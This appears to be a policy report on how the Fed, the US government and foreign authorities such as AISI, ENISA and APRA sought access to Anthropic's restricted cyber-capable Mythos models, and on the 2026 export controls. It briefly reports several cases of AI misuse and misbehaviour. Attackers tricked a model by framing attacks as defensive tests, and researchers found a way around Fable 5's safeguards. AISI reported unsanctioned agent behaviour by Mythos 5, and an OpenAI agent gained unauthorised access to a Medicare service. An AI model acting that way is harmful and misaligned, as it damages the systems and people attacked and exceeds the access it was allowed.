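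Warsh did not say who was deciding whether the Fed got access. Anthropic chose its own partners in April and could presumably have included the Fed. But Warsh described lobbying other parts of the government, not negotiating with Anthropic, which fits agency technology chiefs' complaints about the White House. The June export-control directive does not explain the delay, because the Fed had already been without Mythos Preview for two months when the directive began. The directive applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it ended two weeks before the hearing.

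As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that the Fed has received Mythos Preview or any of its successors. In November, Fed staff were preparing contingency plans for several AI outcomes, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). Planning for an attack does not require the model, so the plans do not show whether the Fed has access.

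The rules have become more favourable since the summer. Anthropic's highest tier, introduced in October, is meant for systems like Fedwire, which the Fed could apply to test. But the Fed would still not decide alone, because the US government helps to review those applications.

### Did the Fed need it?

CNBC wrote that the lack of access had left the Fed vulnerable while other institutions patched their weaknesses, and that it was unclear whether the Fed could start patching its own without Mythos. The second point is too pessimistic, because the Fed could have started with other models and with flaws that others reported, although neither would have fully replaced Mythos.

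Much of the Fed's software is presumably also used by other organizations. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation uses Mythos to find a flaw in an operating system, the Fed benefits once it installs the patch. Federal technology chiefs who could not get the model arranged to receive reports of flaws as early as possible, sped up their patching and automated more of the repair work, according to Washington Technology. These steps help whichever model finds the flaw.

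Reports from outsiders do not help with software that only the Fed can see. Fedwire must contain some code written specially for it, and the way the Fed connects and configures its systems is also unique. No Glasswing partner would find a mistake in either unless the Fed hired it to look. To check these, the Fed needed its own capable model, or a contractor or another agency that had one. CISA might have been able to help from June.

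The authorities could have used models other than Mythos. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They were arguing for lifting the export-control directive, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but independent tests broadly support them. GPT-5.5, on general sale from late April, came fairly close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, although only with its safeguards off.

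Mythos Preview had a much larger lead on the harder targets in ExploitBench. This lead matters less to a defender than to an attacker, because engineers can often repair a flaw without a working exploit. But an exploit helps them decide what to fix first, and a central bank's payment system is probably among the harder targets.

The Fed could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending information about Fedwire to a private company. But such models were several months behind the best closed ones, so they would probably have missed more vulnerabilities.

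The points above cover only what was technically possible. Warsh was asking for "a whole range" of models, so the Fed may have had trouble getting the alternatives too. The Fed has not said which models its staff were already using.

It is also uncertain how much any model would have helped. Barbaccia said that the evaluations he had seen came from laboratories, and that it was still unclear how well Mythos would work against a network with alarms and human defenders. He gave the example of a flaw that an attacker could use only during a few nanoseconds while a computer starts up. An agency has to work out which flaws are real dangers and protect its most valuable systems first. One of Washington Technology's sources called access "not some magical silver bullet". If the Fed's engineers already had more known flaws than they could fix, another list would have helped only by changing which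 ones they fixed first.

Even so, the Fed operates Fedwire, and its three months without the model are hard to justify. So many banks depend on Fedwire that finding even one serious flaw that other tools had missed would have made the effort worthwhile. The Fed would have had to protect its code and Anthropic would have had to trust another user, but Anthropic had already accepted similar risks with JPMorgan.

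The case for direct access is weaker for the Fed as a supervisor. It could have judged how dangerous Mythos was to banks by using CAISI's test results, if CAISI shared them, and by asking the five banks with access what they had found. Using Mythos directly would mainly have helped the Fed's examiners understand the banks' answers.

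## How Washington came to decide who else could have access

On 21 April 2026 the Treasury was still negotiating to get Mythos Preview. Eight days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to more companies. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was approving the users of the model's successor, Mythos 5.

### The White House's objection

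Anthropic had proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an unnamed administration official confirmed the White House's objection. Officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

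The security worry was reasonable. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos, and every new partner adds accounts that an intruder could steal. The worry about computing power had more to do with the government's interests as a customer. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected it in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government.

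The objection apparently had no legal force, but Anthropic had good reason to listen, because it was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court and had only just begun to repair relations with the White House. It seems to have waited about a month. On 2 June it added about 150 partners, twice as many as it had proposed in April. Officials had probably changed their minds by then, though they have not said so publicly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies, starting in late April.

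### The executive order

On the day of that expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

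The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities exceed a certain threshold. The agencies set the threshold through classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers, but outsiders cannot know where the threshold lies.

The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for models above the threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

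The government's 30-day preview ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be much earlier than the public release. Many accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. The government's preview could start on 2 August, three months before the public release. The framework also covers a model like Mythos that may never go on general sale.

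The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. It also gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so a bank that the government and a developer leave off the list of partners has no claim under it. The only guidance on choosing partners is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work on the tests and the framework. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The Treasury's role gave American financial officials a say in how the government allocates models, although the Fed was still asking for access six weeks later.

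Another part of the order favours wider access. It tells CISA to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A small bank could benefit, but "where appropriate" allows officials to offer it something weaker than a restricted model.

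### Gold Eagle

The order also gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, coordinates efforts to confirm them, and sets priorities for patching. It is also meant to stop several teams from scanning the same software while nobody scans the rest.

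Such a clearing house could reduce the need for direct access, because a small bank could learn of flaws that a larger bank with Mythos had found in software they both use. Like the outside reports available to the Fed, it would help much less with software that only one bank uses.

Gold Eagle can only coordinate, however. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that the initiative does not order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, with support from the other departments.

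Data protection is a serious gap, because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker. Hackers broke into the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November, which showed that the department's systems are a realistic target, though there are no reports that they reached Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

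### The directive of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm, and from then on it needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model.

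The rule applied in the United States as well as abroad. It covered anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, companies incorporated in other countries, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The department can issue them quickly because it does not have to write a general rule first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

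The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, which it has not published.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the directive did not tell it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American bank's account, for example, might have hundreds of users, some of them foreign citizens working in New York, and Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality that same evening.

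Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Mythos Preview, which had alarmed finance ministries in April. About 200 organisations in Project Glasswing kept their access to it, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, while the general public lost Fable, a newer model with a filter. This makes some sense if officials trusted the vetting of Glasswing partners more than Fable's filter.

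Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, fits that explanation. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved group included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) notes that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. For four days, selected users had access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, while no customers could use Fable 5.

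The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Glasswing partners | Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Glasswing partners |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations | Glasswing partners |
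| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with others under discussion | Glasswing partners |

In April, Anthropic had chosen its partners itself. By the date in the last row, it no longer needed a licence, but it restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations that the government had approved. It said it was still coordinating with the government to bring back its other partners, domestic and foreign.

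Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not learn from that explanation how to avoid a similar order. Anthropic said more specifically that it had improved its safeguards and offered the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. The offer of computing power also partly addresses the complaint officials had made in April.

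### Is access to a model an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, analyses the two legal provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

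Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world. A Canadian programmer in Toronto or a French engineer at a bank in Chicago is not an obvious military intelligence risk.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends questions and receives answers but never gets the model's weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

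The Commerce Department could reply that access lets foreigners copy the model indirectly. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this reply weak. Engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. If difficult copying of this kind does not make ordinary software a controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make every answer from Fable a controlled technology.

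An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in a letter whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

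Kessler's testimony a month later answered only part of this. He declined to describe an analysis by his own bureau and said assessing models was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding makes the directive harder to justify, though officials could still argue that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

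### The pattern spreads

No similar letter to OpenAI has become public. But on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved these partners. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Either way, officials knew who the first users would be and could have objected.

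OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. The restriction had ended by 10 August, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's general model. It went further than the June order by delaying the public release, which the order does not mention. The order describes a preview for the government before trusted partners get a model.

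At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August, after three AI companies commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was supposed to set out how the government must protect the models it receives, including rules on confidentiality and insider risks, and which trusted partners would get early access.

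The public cannot check whether it does, because the White House decided not to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both may be right if the companies accepted the terms without signing anything.

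Some in the industry fear that developers who were not briefed will not join the framework because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). That would weaken the framework, because the government already had agreements or regular contact with the largest developers, so the framework adds most by bringing in new ones.

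By the autumn, American users had priority and the government had a role in approving access even when there was no emergency. Anthropic again put American organisations first when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. Since October, the company has reviewed every application for its highest tier of access together with the US government.

### Should the state control access?

Officials wanted above all to keep the models away from hostile governments. Concern about military intelligence services in China and Russia drove the government's aggressive approach to both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report carried by the Sri Lankan outlet Hiru News. The government has an advantage over AI companies in screening customers because an intelligence agency may know that a customer is a front for a foreign spy service, which a company's check of the customer's documents might not reveal.

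*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, objects that restrictions will not fully prevent such technology from spreading, and that holding back a finished model does not slow the development of the next one. Both points are correct, but restrictions can be justified even if they only delay the spread. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which would give defenders roughly that long to patch.

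That argument supports restricting attackers' access, but not defenders'. From 12 to 26 June, the directive took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were supposed to be using the time. They still had Mythos Preview, so the loss was probably modest. A power company or bank that relied on Fable 5 to check its code lost that model for almost three weeks, although it could use others.

A democratic argument also favours state control. In April a private company decided that JPMorgan would have Mythos and that thousands of other banks would not. A government answers to voters and can consider the whole financial system, including small banks that companies may have little commercial reason to serve. Anthropic accepted part of this argument even as it protested against the directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it acts under a law with a transparent and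 fair process based on technical facts.

But a government is accountable only if people can see what it has decided and why. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies. Kessler told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about speed, since a general rule can take months to write and a dangerous model can spread in days. But the need for speed is a much better reason for a sudden temporary halt than for keeping the criteria secret afterwards.

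The government has sensible reasons to classify the tests themselves. Publishing them would reveal to adversaries which abilities the United States fears most, and developers could train their models to stay just under the threshold. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners. The government could publish the security standards that a bank must meet, for example, without revealing anything about how it tests models.

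RUSI worries that secrecy and one-to-one negotiations give officials too much influence over the companies. Being a trusted partner may be worth a lot of money, and a company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. A published standard for the whole industry would make it easier for companies to resist unreasonable demands. RUSI also asks whether 30 days is the minimum the government needs for a review or just the period the two sides could agree on. The cut from 90 days suggests that it was a product of negotiation.

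Government contracts give officials further influence. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates it. Other agencies then look for exceptions, as they did when they wanted Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

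Critics also object to the sudden policy changes. In under three weeks, the government banned foreign access, approved a list of American users and then lifted the ban. Chatham House argues that this unpredictability is bad for investors, and that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes leaves everyone less prepared for a shared crisis such as a global financial crash. Officials could answer that prioritizing American defenders only delays access for allies. But even a delay exposes the United States to financial risk, because an outage at a foreign bank can leave American banks waiting for payments.

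Together, these arguments support a role for the state in deciding who gets the most dangerous models, but not the way Washington took on that role in June. The government would keep most of the security benefits if it used a short emergency power, published its reasons, and then chose users by open criteria.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

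Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of requirement the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model long before a 30-day preview began, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

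Any of the three would give the government a firmer legal basis for blocking a release than the export rules Lutnick used in June. But a power to block a model does not determine who may use a model that its developer offers only to selected organisations. To give that choice a legal basis too, Congress would have to decide who picks the trusted partners, what standards those partners must meet, and how a bank left off the list could appeal.

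## How other governments and international bodies sought access

American agencies that wanted access to Mythos had to persuade both Anthropic and the US government, and from late April foreign authorities effectively had to do the same. Foreign bodies relied mostly on voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, and the US government interfered with these arrangements twice, in June and in September.

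| Who sought or received access | Kind of access | When (2026) | What Anthropic granted | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Evaluation | From April | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Voluntary; the first version was an early one |
| British banks | Access for supervised firms | April | Reportedly Mythos Preview | None reported |
| Finance ministries and central banks, through the FSB's chair | Briefing on flaws | By 19 May | A promise to brief them | None reported |
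| European Commission | Briefing on flaws | Spring | Limited progress by early June | None reported |
| Selected Australian organisations | Defensive | June | Access to Mythos | A US order suspended foreign access to the newest models within days |
| ENISA (EU) | Evaluation | Talks until 10 September | Mythos 5 | Secure arrangements in Europe; no Mythos 5.1 at that point |
| AISI (Britain) | Evaluation before release | September | No Mythos 5.1 | The White House wanted American tests first |

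A supervisor could also act without access to the model. On 29 April Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers to warn that models such as Claude Mythos sharply reduce the time available to deal with a flaw. Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy, according to *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). The visible text recommends good practices and does not mention a request for access. AISI had published its first results on Mythos Preview 16 days earlier, so the supervisor could have based its warning on public evidence.

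### The briefing for finance ministries and central banks

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic for a briefing in his role as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). By 19 May the company had agreed to tell finance ministries and central banks about vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026) cites Financial Times reports that Anthropic intended to demonstrate weaknesses in the global financial system. Neither Anthropic nor the FSB commented publicly.

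Several governments had already asked Anthropic for the model or details of its findings, and a joint briefing requested through the FSB could serve many of them at once. No ministry would have to convince Anthropic that it could keep the model safe.

But a frank briefing was difficult because the FSB's members include China, and keeping these capabilities from China was one of Washington's main aims. Anthropic could not describe an unpatched flaw in a payment program to every member without also telling governments that might exploit it. It could have briefed members separately, or told all of them only about flaws that already had patches. Separate briefings would have been more useful to the ministries Anthropic trusted, but would have lost much of the benefit of going through the FSB.

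It is unclear whether the briefings took place or what the ministries learned from them. In August, Bailey made a broader request in a letter to the G20, asking governments to prioritise the safe release of such models. Even a detailed list of flaws would not have met that request. The FSB was also preparing guidance on how financial firms should use AI, but it does not cover criminals' use of the technology.

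### British banks and Mythos

McCann reports that Anthropic gave British banks access to Mythos Preview in April, but does not name the banks. A June speech by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) described the original users as about 50 large American companies, which is hard to reconcile with McCann's account. Anthropic may have promised the British banks access in April and admitted them in June, when it added partners outside the United States.

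Any British bank that already had Mythos Preview could keep using it during the American export ban. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first, so even a London bank in the programme could have had an older model than its competitors in New York.

### AISI and the American review

AISI had better access than other foreign bodies in the spring and summer. It tested Mythos Preview in April and later published a report on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office statement quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

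Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

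Anthropic gave no reason at the time, but a likely one emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly also kept AISI from testing Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

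A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Only a few weeks earlier, however, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had already finished with Astra, or they applied the policy less strictly than the official suggested.

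A government can reasonably patch its own systems before more people get a powerful hacking tool. But AISI is an allied government's testing body, and giving it a model is much less risky than giving dozens more companies access. A short wait would do little harm if the developer postponed the release until AISI had finished testing, but if the launch date stays fixed, the American review can use up all of AISI's testing time.

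AISI could still test the public version, Fable 5.1, but its filter would have hidden much of what an attacker could do without it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of the report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies had responded to Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original request.

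Four weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. It is unclear whether AISI tested it first. The US government had apparently stopped objecting by then, and Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply for Mythos instead of offering it only to a set of American ones.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, used the older Mythos 5 for comparison. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June, so the test does not show whether AISI had access to Mythos 5.2.

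Financial authorities outside Britain also have an interest in AISI's access to restricted models, because the main official analyses of the danger to the financial system relied on AISI's tests. If AISI could test only older models, supervisors without their own access would lose one of their main sources of evidence. CAISI could fill part of the gap, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more capacity overall. Foreign supervisors would also depend on the US government to publish CAISI's results.

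British commentators disagreed about the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought the weakness was that testing was voluntary, and wanted governments to make independent tests mandatory.

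The British government is seeking powers to inspect AI companies. Such a law would help most when a developer prefers not to cooperate. It might also have helped in September, when the White House only made a request, because Anthropic could have replied that British law left it no choice. It would help much less against a binding American order. Anthropic would have to break one country's law or the other's, and might prefer to stop selling its models in Britain.

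### ENISA's three-month wait

In early June ENISA seemed about to get Mythos, but the talks continued all summer. On 10 September EU spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, The New Indian Express reported. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the three-month delay from the model's release to selected partners.

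The June export directive lasted 18 days, so it explains only part of the wait. ENISA and Anthropic also had to agree on how to keep the model secure in Europe. After the directive ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over the return of its foreign partners. Public accounts do not show which of these took longest.

ENISA received Mythos 5 nine days after Anthropic released a better model, Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that ENISA did not have the newer model.

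ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had clearly outperformed Mythos 5 in Irregular's test of long attacks. The model ENISA obtained after months of negotiation was therefore probably worse at hacking than one it already had. Mythos 5 could still be useful, because a second model may find flaws that the first misses. It would be more useful if ENISA could use Astra only with its filters on, but Regnier did not say whether this was the case.

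Regnier's announcement covered only ENISA. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, could benefit if ENISA passed on what it learned. But ENISA's access did not allow the central bank to run its own tests or euro-area banks to search their own code with the model.

The European Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to demand more than ENISA received, but its relations with the developers may soon worsen. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that, after the summer's break-ins by their models, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation could produce evidence that ENISA would not get by asking, but it could also make the companies more careful about what they share voluntarily.

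### What APRA means by sovereign access risk

In early June, Anthropic gave selected Australian organisations access to Mythos. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models. Therese McCarthy Hockey, a member of APRA, discussed the lesson for banks in a speech in Melbourne. *‘Fight fire with fire’* (Suljanovic, 2026) reported the speech on 24 June, while the order was still in force.

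Sovereign access risk, a term APRA uses, is the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts off a model on which firms or authorities depend. For example, an Australian bank may depend on a single foreign model for an important business process or for part of its cyber defence. A foreign government's decision could interrupt that service, as could an outage or an attack on the developer.

That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier AI. They called for swift action and said the danger was months away, not years. American agencies were urging their allies to strengthen their defences while another part of the US government was keeping the newest models from them.

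Using several suppliers protects a bank less against sovereign access risk than against ordinary outages. A bank worried about outages can sign contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI, since the two are unlikely to fail on the same day. But both companies are under US jurisdiction. In late June both were restricting their newest models, Anthropic under the export directive and OpenAI at the government's request. For sovereign access risk, a bank with two American suppliers may therefore have only one source of supply, like the twenty banks that shared a component.

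The harm also depends on what a bank uses the model for. Suppose one bank searches its code for flaws four times a year, while another uses a model around the clock to decide which security alarms need attention. If both lose access for three weeks, the first can postpone its search or use a weaker model. The second needs a replacement the same day and staff who still know how to do the work.

APRA wants boards to ask who controls access to a model, where it runs and what the firm would do without it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has also told boards to treat foreign control of AI suppliers as their responsibility, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. The dependence on foreign suppliers goes well beyond AI. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial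 system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. It also reports that APRA's 2027 stress test will model disruption caused by AI for the first time.

The June suspension did limited damage, as far as is known. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say the danger lies in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. They also note that companies and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Another suspension could last longer, and by then banks may rely on the models for more tasks.

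APRA hopes that sharing information will make up for some of the missing access. It expects firms with early access to tell their peers and suppliers what they learn, and it holds meetings where banks, payment companies, regulators and the Signals Directorate can exchange information. Commonwealth Bank, which has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, has said it will share what it knows with smaller lenders (Croft, 2026, *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights*). This spreads the benefit of access within Australia but offers little protection if every Australian firm loses access to the model at the same time.

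### Could a treaty guarantee access?

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access. These would be most valuable for organizations whose failure could also harm other countries, such as the operators of large payment systems. The US government showed in June that it can exempt a list of trusted partners. A treaty could set such a list in advance and require notice before any suspension.

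But a treaty is likely to be weakest in an emergency. Trade agreements usually let a government set aside its promises for reasons of national security, which was also the reason the US government gave in June. The United States would probably insist on a similar exception and could then use it in the situation that worries APRA. A promise of 30 days' notice may be more realistic than one of permanent access, and it would give a central bank time to switch to another model.

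The United States would also have to trust its partner's vetting. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used one of the company's models to attack about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group had tricked the model by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests. If a treaty let Australia choose the users, a mistake in its vetting could give a similar group access to a much stronger model.

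AISI's experience shows the value and the weakness of informal cooperation between allies. The US government apparently reversed its request less than three weeks after the request became public, without a treaty. But AISI had already missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Australia is also turning to domestic law. In November it announced plans for an AI regulator and new duties for frontier developers, including third-party evaluation of their models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plans as a response to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service. Such a law could give Australian authorities better evidence about dangerous models, but it would not oblige the US government to let an Australian bank use them.

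### Models built at home

A country that trained its own frontier model would not need another government's permission to use one. But Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders once would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much to match them again three years later. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

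Woodward and Rogoyski also propose that countries pool their money. Ten countries with equal budgets could spend ten times as much as one alone, but if costs keep growing at the same pace, they will rise tenfold in roughly two to three years. Members would therefore have to keep raising their budgets, and they would have to agree on who could use the model in a crisis.

Australia's cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in the country, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). This could bring investment and expertise, and Australia might gain some bargaining power from hosting the computers. But it would not remove sovereign access risk, because Anthropic would still be an American company, and the June directive restricted whom it could serve regardless of where they were.

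The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* argues that the government can mark a document for Australian eyes only, but the marking does not settle who controls an AI capability developed from that document. A central bank similarly needs to know who can switch the model off, and the location of the data centre only partly answers that.

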